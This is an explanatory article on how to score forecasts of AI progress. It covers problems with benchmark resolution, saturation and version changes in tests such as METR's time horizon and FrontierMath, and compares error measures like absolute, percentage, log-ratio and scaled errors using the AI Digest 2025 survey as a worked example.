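# How to Score Forecasts of AI Progress Across Different Benchmarks and Scales

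## Forecasts of AI progress and why their scores are hard to compare

A forecast of AI progress is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, or how they will affect the world, by a stated time. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened and measuring how close it came. AI researchers, company leaders, professional forecasters and interested amateurs make these predictions, and several groups now collect them in surveys and tournaments so that someone can check them later.

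Most of the predictions take one of a few forms. Some give a test score by a date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls estimating in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Some give a sum of money. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach an annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026 (that month's revenue times twelve). Others give the probability that an event will happen. Cotra, for example, gave a 10% chance to the near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026.

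The last form of forecast is the date of a milestone. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2037 among the public and 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The institute also asked how long a task AI would manage at the same success rate by the end of 2026. The answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Both questions concern the same ability, but a scorer would measure errors on the first in years and on the second in hours.

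### The parts of a forecast

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure what AI systems can do. Most benchmark scores are a percentage of tasks solved, but some use other units. For example, METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a human expert, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

The *resolution* of a forecasting question is the official answer that a scorer compares the forecasts against. It may be a number, a date, or a yes or no.

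Forecasts differ in how much information they give. A *point forecast* is a single number, such as Cotra's $110 billion for revenue. Most people who give one mean their median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. An *interval* is a range and the probability that the outcome will land inside it. Cotra put the 20th percentile for revenue at $60 billion and the 80th at $300 billion, so $60 billion to $300 billion is a 60% interval. This interval extends much further above the median than below it, as forecasts of fast-growing quantities often do.

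A *predictive distribution* assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes. Cotra's three figures give a rough one: a 20% chance of less than $60 billion, 30% of $60 billion to $110 billion, 30% of $110 billion to $300 billion, and 20% of more. A yes/no event needs only one probability, since a 10% chance of yes leaves 90% for no. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave fuller distributions when it ranked AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of historic technologies. On average, the experts put 35% on an impact comparable to that of electricity, 24% on one comparable to agriculture, 11% on one comparable to the rise of humans, and the remaining 30% on smaller impacts.

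A *baseline forecast* is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a scorer compares with human forecasts. When Cotra made her predictions for 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's tasks was a little under five hours, so a no-change baseline for the end of the year was about five hours. Continuing the trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, gave somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra's median was 24 hours, because recent progress had perhaps been quicker than the long-run trend. Most of the difference between 5 and 24 hours therefore came from the trend, and only the last few hours came from Cotra's own judgement.

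### Scale, saturation and difficulty

It is easy to score a single forecast by taking the difference between the forecast and the outcome, but harder to combine several questions into one overall score.

Questions differ in *scale*. If a forecaster misses a benchmark score by 8 percentage points, a revenue figure by $8 billion and a time horizon by 8 hours, the average miss is 8, but that number has no meaningful unit. If the scorer writes the revenue in millions of dollars, the average jumps to 2,672 and the other two questions hardly affect it, although the forecasts are the same. The three misses also differ in size relative to the quantities being forecast. An $8 billion error is modest when the companies earn $110 billion and huge when they earn $5 billion.

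Even within one unit, equal steps may not represent equal progress. Todd attributes some of his own errors to treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. On a steady exponential trend, the rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Benchmarks can also become *saturated*, meaning that their best scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level that any model has been seen to reach. They call a benchmark stagnated if the top models are tied at a score that later systems may well beat.

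To measure the tie, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the uncertainty in that gap. Suppose the two models score 95% and 93% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Under their formula, which deliberately discounts the size of large test sets, the uncertainty is about 7 points, so a 2-point gap is little evidence of a real difference. This case scores 0.92 on their index, which runs from 0 to 1, and they label that very high. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied were saturated.

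Saturation distorts the scoring of forecasts because it limits how large an error can be. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. Forecasts of 97% and 100% for the next model therefore differ by little more than one problem, and both will probably look excellent. The ceiling also limits the errors of people who guessed too low. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but the actual score had reached 94% by September. That is a miss of 62 points out of a possible 68, so further progress can add at most six points to it.

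A benchmark with no maximum score can also saturate. METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure it only with tasks long enough that the best systems fail them. Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Forecasts of 10 and 50 hours both fall inside that interval, so a scorer cannot tell from this measurement which was better.

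Finally, questions differ in *difficulty*, meaning how hard the outcome was to foresee, not how hard the tasks are for an AI system. In 2025 most forecasters expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment, and Todd notes that it has not. By contrast, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Someone who answered only the GDP question will have a far better record than someone who answered only the mathematics question, and that difference may come entirely from the choice of question.

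### What scoring is for

People score forecasts of AI progress for several reasons, and the right score depends on the reason.

One purpose of scoring is to rank forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that people who do well can be given more weight on distant questions that nobody can check yet. Ranking requires comparing each person with others who faced the same questions, so it hardly matters whether everyone was too high or too low.

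Another use of scores is to compare methods or kinds of forecaster. The same review describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself, who drew on his knowledge of machine learning, were the best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closest to how often the predicted events happened. Comparing calibration requires forecasts that include probabilities, not just point estimates.

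The remaining reason is to learn whether AI is moving faster than people expected. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts for this purpose and concluded that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. A score that ignores the direction of these errors is of little use here.

Ranking forecasters by accuracy and measuring whether AI progress outran expectations can require different scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best systems reach 60% and 40% on two benchmarks. Ana forecast 50% for both, so she was 10 points too low on the first and 10 points too high on the second. Ben forecast 54% and 34%, 6 points too low each time. Ben should rank first, because his average miss was 6 points and Ana's was 10. But Ana's misses cancel out, so progress matched her forecasts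 on average, while it ran 6 points ahead of Ben's.

### The AI Digest survey

One survey is varied enough to illustrate all of these problems. AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the design. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and nearly all its questions asked for forecasts of the situation on 31 December 2025. After filtering, the organisers had 421 respondents. They supplied background for each question, including the current best result and, for the benchmarks, human performance. Respondents could add an 80% interval to their numerical forecasts, but only a minority did.

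Five questions concerned benchmarks, one concerned revenue and one public opinion. Four more each asked for the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level of risk from its models in one area. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. Epoch AI, which published the results with the organisers, lists the first three as having happened. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework during the year, so the fourth question has no answer.

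The organisers recruited respondents mainly through social media and a newsletter, so they were not a representative sample of any particular group. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If their forecasts turn out to be accurate, that is evidence about people who already expected rapid progress, but much weaker evidence about AI experts in general, let alone the public.

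The respondents also differed in which questions they answered and what they knew at the time. Every question was optional, and 380 people gave a forecast for the first benchmark in the table below, while 317 gave one for revenue. In the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, with a reported score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best had been 2%. Before the announcement, the median respondent had expected a score below 24% by the end of 2025. Cotra had submitted her answers about a week before the announcement. The same question was easier for people who answered in January, because they could already know about o3's score.

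The table lists the seven numerical questions with the values and resolutions Epoch AI reports. The starting values for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath predate o3, and a few other figures have known flaws.

| Question | What it measures | Value at forecast | Median forecast | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks; 0 is the starting code, 1 a strong reference solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
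| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real problems from Python software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional-level cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer, such as editing a spreadsheet | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Hundreds of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI company revenue | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
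| Public concern | Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, in Gallup's polls | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Unlike on the other benchmarks, a system can score above 1 on RE-Bench by improving on the reference solution. Binksmith and colleagues put the maximum at around 2. An error of 0.5 is therefore large on RE-Bench but negligible on SWE-bench Verified, where scores are in percentage points.

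AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the "median forecast" in each row is the median of the respondents' own medians. The middle respondent may differ from question to question, so no one person need have given all seven answers, but the median is still a useful summary of what the group expected. The AI Futures Project judged it "about right on benchmarks", too low on revenue and too high on public concern. That is a reasonable reading of the table by eye, but it doesn't specify how close a forecast must be to count as about right, or how to weigh a miss in dollars against a miss in percentage points.

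## Fixing the question, the outcome and the scoring rule in advance

A score compares a forecast with a resolution, so a mistake in the resolution carries over into the score, and no formula can remove it afterwards. Most of the numerical questions in the AI Digest survey had a problem of this kind. A scorer can avoid many of these problems by settling a few things before anyone forecasts: which version of the benchmark counts, who runs it, how many attempts a system gets and how much money it may spend, the cut-off date, the starting value, the range of possible outcomes, what to do if the question can't be resolved as written, and the scoring rule.

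### Which test, and whose result

Epoch AI first listed the best OSWorld score of 2025 as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. Corrections can also reverse a ranking. A forecast of 75% was worse than the median against the first figure, with an error of 8.7 points, but better against the second, with an error of 2.4. The correction also affected Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a play-money prediction market tied to the survey question. It paid out on the band from 70% to 80%, but at 66.3% it would have paid out on the band below.

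The maintainers of OSWorld replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025 and have since reworded the instructions of about 10% of them. Another 10% rely on live web pages, which can change. The starting score of 24.5% and the final 72.6% therefore come from substantially different tests. Successor benchmarks cause similar confusion. *Checking in on AI-2027* graded a forecast about OSWorld using scores on a newer version, OSWorld-Verified. After a reader pointed out the mismatch, the post acknowledged the difference but still treats the two versions as interchangeable. Scorers should make such judgements before seeing the scores.

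Sometimes a forecast has to be resolved with results from only part of a benchmark. The organisers asked for the best average score on the original seven RE-Bench tasks, but the resolution of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of them. The tasks' estimated maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53. They average 1.82 over all seven tasks, but could average anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03 over five, depending on which two are missing. The Cybench resolution has the same problem, but it is less serious. As Ajeya Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. Including the missing task would have made the score either 80% or 82.5%, which hardly matters when the median forecast was 62%.

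For FrontierMath, the starting and final scores came from different testers. The 24% that respondents saw was OpenAI's own result for o3, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose runs often produce lower scores. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was about 18.7%. The year's gain was therefore 16.7 points measured from OpenAI's starting score, or about 22 points measured from Epoch AI's. A respondent who correctly predicted a 22-point gain and added it to 24% would have forecast 46% and missed by more than five points.

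### Attempts, budget and cut-off date

A system that can try a problem several times and keep its best answer will score higher than one that gets a single try. Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified. They excluded o3's reported 71.7%, for which OpenAI had counted the best of five attempts, because software engineers don't normally have the hidden tests that would show which attempt succeeded. On RE-Bench, however, they accepted a Claude 3.5 Sonnet score based on 128 attempts at each task, because this cost less than hiring human experts. Both rules are sensible, but a forecaster could not have guessed either one.

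The choice of rule can change how a forecast looks. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, took 72% as its starting point for SWE-bench Verified and predicted 85% by mid-2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best score by then was 74.5%. Measured from 72%, that is a gain of 2.5 points where the scenario had 13. But the best single-attempt score in December 2024 was 62%, and from there the gain was 12.5 points. (A forecaster who started from 62% might, of course, have predicted less than 85%.)

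The cut-off date also needs care, because a model's release, its test and the publication of its score can be weeks apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that METR does not try to cover every notable model. In August 2026 it still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a question asks for the longest time horizon METR has published by 31 December, the outcome depends partly on which models METR had time to test.

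A fuller FrontierMath question for the 2025 survey might have read: "What is the highest score on the original FrontierMath problems, from Epoch AI's own runs under its standard settings, for any model released by 31 December 2025, as shown on Epoch AI's website on 31 January 2026?" The wording is clumsy, but people who disagree about AI would resolve the question the same way.

### Starting values and possible ranges

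Many forecasters multiply the current value by the growth they expect, so an error in the starting value carries over into the forecast. The organisers gave $4.7 billion as the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but that sum included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the end-of-2024 total at about $6.4 billion. Revenue reached $30.4 billion in December 2025, which is 6.5 times the first figure and 4.8 times the second.

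Suppose a respondent expected revenue to triple. From a starting figure of $4.7 billion, the forecast would be $14.1 billion and the error $16.3 billion. From $6.4 billion, they would be $19.2 billion and $11.2 billion. Nearly a third of the original error therefore comes from the starting figure the organisers supplied, and the rest from the respondent.

The Cybench question had the same flaw. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. A scorer can reduce the effect of such errors by asking forecasters to record the starting value they used, and by publicly correcting any wrong value before the question closes.

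Forecasters also need to know which outcomes are possible. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' estimated maximums. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents had not considered the limit. Stating the range in the question would have prevented some of these forecasts, though the limit is only an estimate.

### Questions that break

When OpenAI changed its risk framework in April 2025, it dropped the category that the survey's persuasion question relied on. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unresolved as well, because the new framework tracked those risks differently. The final results instead resolve it as "yes", which makes the median respondent's 30% a poor forecast. If the organisers had left the question unresolved, that forecast would not have been scored.

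The revenue question also ran into a problem, though a less obvious one. The question asked for publicly reported revenue, but in 2025 xAI bought the social network X, whose advertising income has little to do with AI. The organisers then had to estimate how much of xAI's revenue came from AI products.

Loose wording causes the same trouble. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year an AI system would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain their work well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Cotra also asked two AI models to judge an easier forecast, that AI could organise a child's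 birthday party. One judged that this had probably happened but had not been documented, and the other that it probably had not happened. The wording left unclear whether the forecast was about what AI could do or what someone had shown it doing.

When a question breaks, the scorer usually drops it, lets a named judge decide, or switches to a substitute measure chosen in advance. Dropping it is simplest but can bias the scores, as the later example of METR's time horizon shows.

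### Forecasts made before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was open, so respondents were in effect answering two different FrontierMath questions. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was much too low before the announcement and somewhat too high after it. The combined median of 40% was close to the actual 40.7% in large part because the survey mixed early and late respondents.

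The timing of forecasts also affects individual rankings. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 forecast before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. According to the AI Futures Project, its own Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st overall (roughly the top 10%) but 8th in the early group (roughly the top 6%). His colleague Jonas Vollmer, who forecast after the announcement, ranked 10th overall and 8th in the later group.

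A shorter answering window works better than splitting the leaderboard, which is reasonable but leaves smaller groups whose members still answered weeks apart. In the tournament for AI forecasting bots that Metaculus began in July 2024, each question stayed open for only 24 hours, and only the last forecast counted.

### METR's time horizon and its measuring limit

Many forecasts of AI progress use METR's time horizon, and METR has twice changed the test behind it. METR gives an AI system a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it six times on each. It also estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by timing several people and averaging the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used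 an expert's estimate instead.

METR then fits a curve that relates human time to the system's chance of success. If t is the human time in minutes and p the probability of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where α reflects the system's ability and β how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 8 and β = 1, for example, it is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. For an 80% chance of success the horizon is only 98 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long the system itself works, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

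METR's time horizon estimates are quite uncertain. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that errors in the human times may inflate the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. METR also lowered its February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12 in March, after correcting a statistical mistake. A question should therefore state the date on which the scorer will read the figure.

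A scorer can judge a forecast of the doubling time of METR's time horizons with more confidence than a forecast of their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

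In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time, Time Horizon 1.1. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now manage tasks of about a working week. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the old task set, and the new one can be used to measure well beyond it.

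### Scoring an outcome that the test cannot measure

Suppose a question depends on the old task set, and the scorer knows only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Three people forecast 10, 24 and 40 hours. The 10-hour forecast was at least six hours too low. The 24-hour forecast is almost certainly better, because it is closer to any true value above 17 hours, the midpoint between the two. The midpoint between 24 and 40 hours is 32, and the measurement doesn't show whether the true value is above or below it, so the scorer can only call those two forecasts a tie.

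Forecasts with probabilities lose less information because the scorer can turn the question into "Will the horizon be at least 16 hours?" and grade the probability each forecaster gave to "yes". Cotra's 20th percentile for the end of 2026 was 15 hours, which implies a probability of slightly under 80%. Cotra described the 80th percentile as too long for METR to bound accurately but probably around 40 hours in reality.

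Dropping questions whose test has become too easy to measure further progress would bias the results. Tests become too easy when AI improves faster than their designers planned for, which is also when forecasts of slow progress are most wrong. Dropping those questions would therefore remove from the record some of the worst misses by people who expected slow progress.

### Linking one version of a benchmark to the next

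An alternative is to resolve the question on the new version of the test. This requires a link, a rule that converts scores on one version into scores on the other. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public evidence up to 12 August 2026 to see how well such links work.

Costa took systems that had scores on both versions and fitted a straight line:

new score = α + β × old score + error

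For METR's time horizons, the old and new scores are both base-2 logarithms of the horizon. If the slope β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and growth rates stay the same. Any other value changes the growth rate. Between Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, a doubling on the old version corresponds to 2^1.206, or 2.3-fold, growth on the new one, and 8-fold growth becomes about 12-fold. A forecaster who correctly predicted 8-fold growth on the old version would look much too cautious on the new one.

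The size of that adjustment is uncertain because only seven systems had scores on both versions. At the two ends of the confidence interval, 8-fold growth becomes 8.4-fold or 18-fold. Depending on which single system is left out, β ranges from 1.126 to 1.275. The method also treats the old scores as exact, but they contain errors, which usually make the fitted slope too shallow.

When few systems are shared, it is also easy to miss a real difference. Costa calculates that with seven systems, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting that β differs from 1 only if the difference is about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. Only six systems were shared between MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Their slope was 0.976 on the logit scale, which stretches percentages near 0% and 100%, with a confidence interval from 0.793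 to 1.159. The estimate suggests a constant shift, but the interval also allows a slope substantially different from 1. On raw percentages, the slope for the same six systems was 1.312.

Costa proposes testing a planned set of older systems, spread over the whole range of scores, on both versions. Most forecasting organisers can't arrange this themselves, but they can specify the old version for as long as it works and say which link, if any, they will use after that. Someone resolving a January 2026 forecast on METR's November task set faces this choice now. Cotra expected the new tasks but chose not to allow for how they would change the measure.

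### Choosing the scoring rule before the results

Metaculus argues that anyone comparing track records should commit to a method before collecting any data, because someone who already knows the results can usually find a method that favours the conclusion they want. Many scoring rules are defensible, and some will favour the forecasters the scorer already believes in.

In Metaculus's bot tournament, the same forecasts produced different rankings depending on the scoring method and the questions included. Metaculus ranked the bots by their performance relative to one another, first counting every question equally and then giving less weight to questions with related outcomes. The change moved one bot from 13th place to 6th and another from 18th to 36th, although the second had answered more than 100 questions. A third bot came 40th on the ordinary leaderboard but first in a comparison with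 professional forecasters, partly because that comparison left out a question on which it had done very badly. Metaculus attributes most of these swings to chance, so a scorer who chose a ranking after seeing the results would largely be choosing between chance differences.

Metaculus did not fully meet its own standard. It based the published weights on a leaderboard from 22 September 2024, eleven weeks after the tournament began, and planned to assign weights at each question's launch starting with the next tournament.

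For forecasts of AI progress, the advance commitment should cover the error formula, the weight of each question, how unanswered questions are treated, and whether people who forecast before a major announcement compete with those who forecast after it. If the planned rule turns out to be a bad one, the scorer can still publish a better score, as long as the planned score appears beside it with an explanation of what changed.

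## Scoring single-number forecasts and averaging the errors

The formula used to score forecasts against outcomes can by itself determine whether the forecasts look better or worse than a baseline. The median forecasts in the AI Digest survey look 35% worse than a forecast of no change in 2025 when their errors are averaged one way, and 72% better when the same errors are averaged another way.

In the formulas below, F is the forecast, A is the actual outcome, and S is the starting value, the latest figure available when people made their forecasts.

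### Errors in the question's own units

The *absolute error* is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, whichever of them is higher:

absolute error = |F − A|

The *squared error* multiplies that distance by itself:

squared error = (F − A)²

Absolute error and squared error both depend on the units of the question. They work for any outcome, including zero and negative numbers, and a miss of 2 points counts the same at 4% as at 80%. Squared error gives more weight to large misses. The median forecast was off by 7.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points on Cybench, so the Cybench miss counts 2.8 times as much under absolute error and 7.9 times as much under squared error.

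These measures suit a single question, or several questions in the same unit. When the units differ, the total depends on how the scorer expresses the data. If benchmark scores are written as fractions (80.9% as 0.809) and revenue is in billions of dollars, the median forecast's seven absolute errors add up to 14.85, and revenue accounts for 14.4 of that, or 97%. If benchmark scores are in percentage points instead, revenue's share falls to 26% and Cybench contributes the most. Under squared error with fractions, revenue accounts for 99.97% of the total.

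This has misled professionals too. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a contest covering 1,001 data series, in which one researcher declared a method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error). Another researcher re-examined the data and found that five of the series had dominated the ranking.

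### Errors without units

The commonest way to remove the units is to divide by the outcome:

percentage error = |F − A| / A

Averaging the absolute percentage errors over several questions gives the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. Because each error is divided by the outcome, A, the same miss counts for more when the outcome is small, and the error is infinite when the outcome is zero. A forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100% unless it is negative, but a forecast that is too high can be wrong by any amount. When revenue turned out to be $30.4 billion, a forecast of zero would have had an error of 100%, and a forecast of $100 billion an error of 229%. This limit on the penalty for low forecasts is a problem when studying whether people underestimate AI.

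The symmetric percentage error divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome:

symmetric percentage error = |F − A| / ((F + A) / 2)

The symmetric percentage error is at most 200% when neither number is negative. Forecasting half the outcome and forecasting double the outcome both give 67%. It still inflates misses on small outcomes, and when the outcome is zero, every nonzero forecast scores 200%, whether it is 0.1 or 50. Negative numbers are a worse problem because they can make the error itself negative. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the share of Americans who are optimistic about AI minus the share who are pessimistic, with a median of +4 points and a 20th percentile of −10. If someone forecast +1 and the outcome was −4, the symmetric percentage error would be −333%. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, point out that the measure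 can be negative even though it is supposed to be an absolute value.

The *log ratio* compares the forecast with the outcome by division and then takes the natural logarithm:

log ratio = ln(F / A)

The log ratio is zero for a perfect forecast, positive for one that is too high and negative for one that is too low. Forecasting double the outcome gives +0.69 and forecasting half of it gives −0.69. Scorers who care only about accuracy drop the sign. Only the ratio matters, so forecasting 0.5% when the outcome is 1% is as bad as forecasting 40% when the outcome is 80%. The log ratio suits quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue and METR's time horizons. It is undefined if the forecast or the outcome is zero or negative, and it barely changes between scores near a benchmark's maximum, which is one reason to use the logit for benchmarks.

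Another approach is to divide the forecaster's error by the error of a baseline forecast. Armstrong and Collopy propose the relative absolute error, which uses "no change" as the baseline:

relative absolute error = |F − A| / |S − A|

In their example the forecast is 120, the starting value 105 and the outcome 115. The forecaster missed by 5 and the baseline by 10, so the relative absolute error is 0.5. A value below 1 means that the forecaster beat the baseline. The measure treats small and large outcomes equally, and an outcome of zero causes no problem. It works poorly when the outcome is close to the starting value, because the scorer then divides by a number close to zero.

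Hyndman and Koehler avoid that weakness by dividing by something the outcome can't affect, which is the average size of past changes:

scaled error = |F − A| / Q

Here Q is the average error of a no-change forecast from one period to the next over the known history. The average of these scaled errors is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. Hyndman and Koehler compared the common measures on three ordinary data series, including Disney's monthly share returns and the sales of a lubricant. Only MASE gave usable numbers on all three, because zeros or repeated values made the others infinite or undefined. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) adds that MASE fits the standard statistical test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate, while various other measures do not.

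MASE is harder to use for AI because many benchmarks are too new to have a history. FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3. Growth is a problem even where a history exists. The figures that Binksmith and colleagues gave respondents imply combined revenue of about $1.7 billion in late 2023 and $4.7 billion a year later, a change of $3 billion. The median forecast missed by $14.4 billion, which is 4.8 times that change. The score looks bad mainly because a constant growth rate produces larger dollar changes every year. Taking logarithms of every figure first gives a score of 0.63, meaning the error was smaller than the previous year's growth.

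| Measure | Small outcomes | Large outcomes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Usually add little to a total | Usually dominate a total | Only when the scorer mixes units |
| Squared error | Usually add almost nothing | Dominate even more | Only when the scorer mixes units |
| Percentage error | Inflates misses | Shrinks misses | Outcome is zero or negative |
| Symmetric percentage error | Inflates misses, up to 200% | Shrinks misses | Uninformative at zero, meaningless for some negative values |
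| Log ratio | Only the ratio counts | Only the ratio counts | Forecast or outcome is zero or negative |
| Error divided by the no-change error | Size does not matter | Size does not matter | Outcome equals the starting value |
| Error divided by average past change | Size does not matter | Growth makes misses look worse | No history, or no past change |

### Which number each measure rewards

A forecaster has to reduce a range of possible outcomes to one number, and the best number depends on the error measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company's revenue next year is equally likely to be $10, $20, $30, $60 or $130 billion. The median is $30 billion, and the mean is $50 billion because the $130 billion case pulls it up. The table gives the average error the forecaster should expect from each of three possible answers.

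| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Log ratio without sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2,780 | 34 | 57% | 0.81 |
| $30 billion | 2,280 | 32 | 75% | 0.73 |
| $50 billion | 1,880 | 36 | 139% | 0.83 |

The mean scores best under squared error, and the median scores best under absolute error and the log ratio. $20 billion, which is below the median, scores best under percentage error. All three answers come from the same beliefs, so a scorer who doesn't say which number they want is partly testing whether people guessed the formula.

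Gneiting (2009) proves these results in general in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. For percentage error, dividing by the outcome A is the same as giving each outcome a weight of 1/A, so the best forecast is the median after that reweighting. In the example, the $10 billion case gets 48% of the total weight and the $20 billion case 24%, so the weighted median is $20 billion. Davydenko and Fildes (2016) repeat a similar example in *Forecast Error Measures*, in which every value from 10 to 50 is equally likely. The natural forecast is 30, but 22 has a lower average percentage error.

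With the log ratio, the best forecast is still the ordinary median, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes. This holds only if the scorer averages the absolute values of the log ratios. If the scorer squares them instead, the best forecast is the geometric mean of the possible outcomes, which is about $34 billion in the example.

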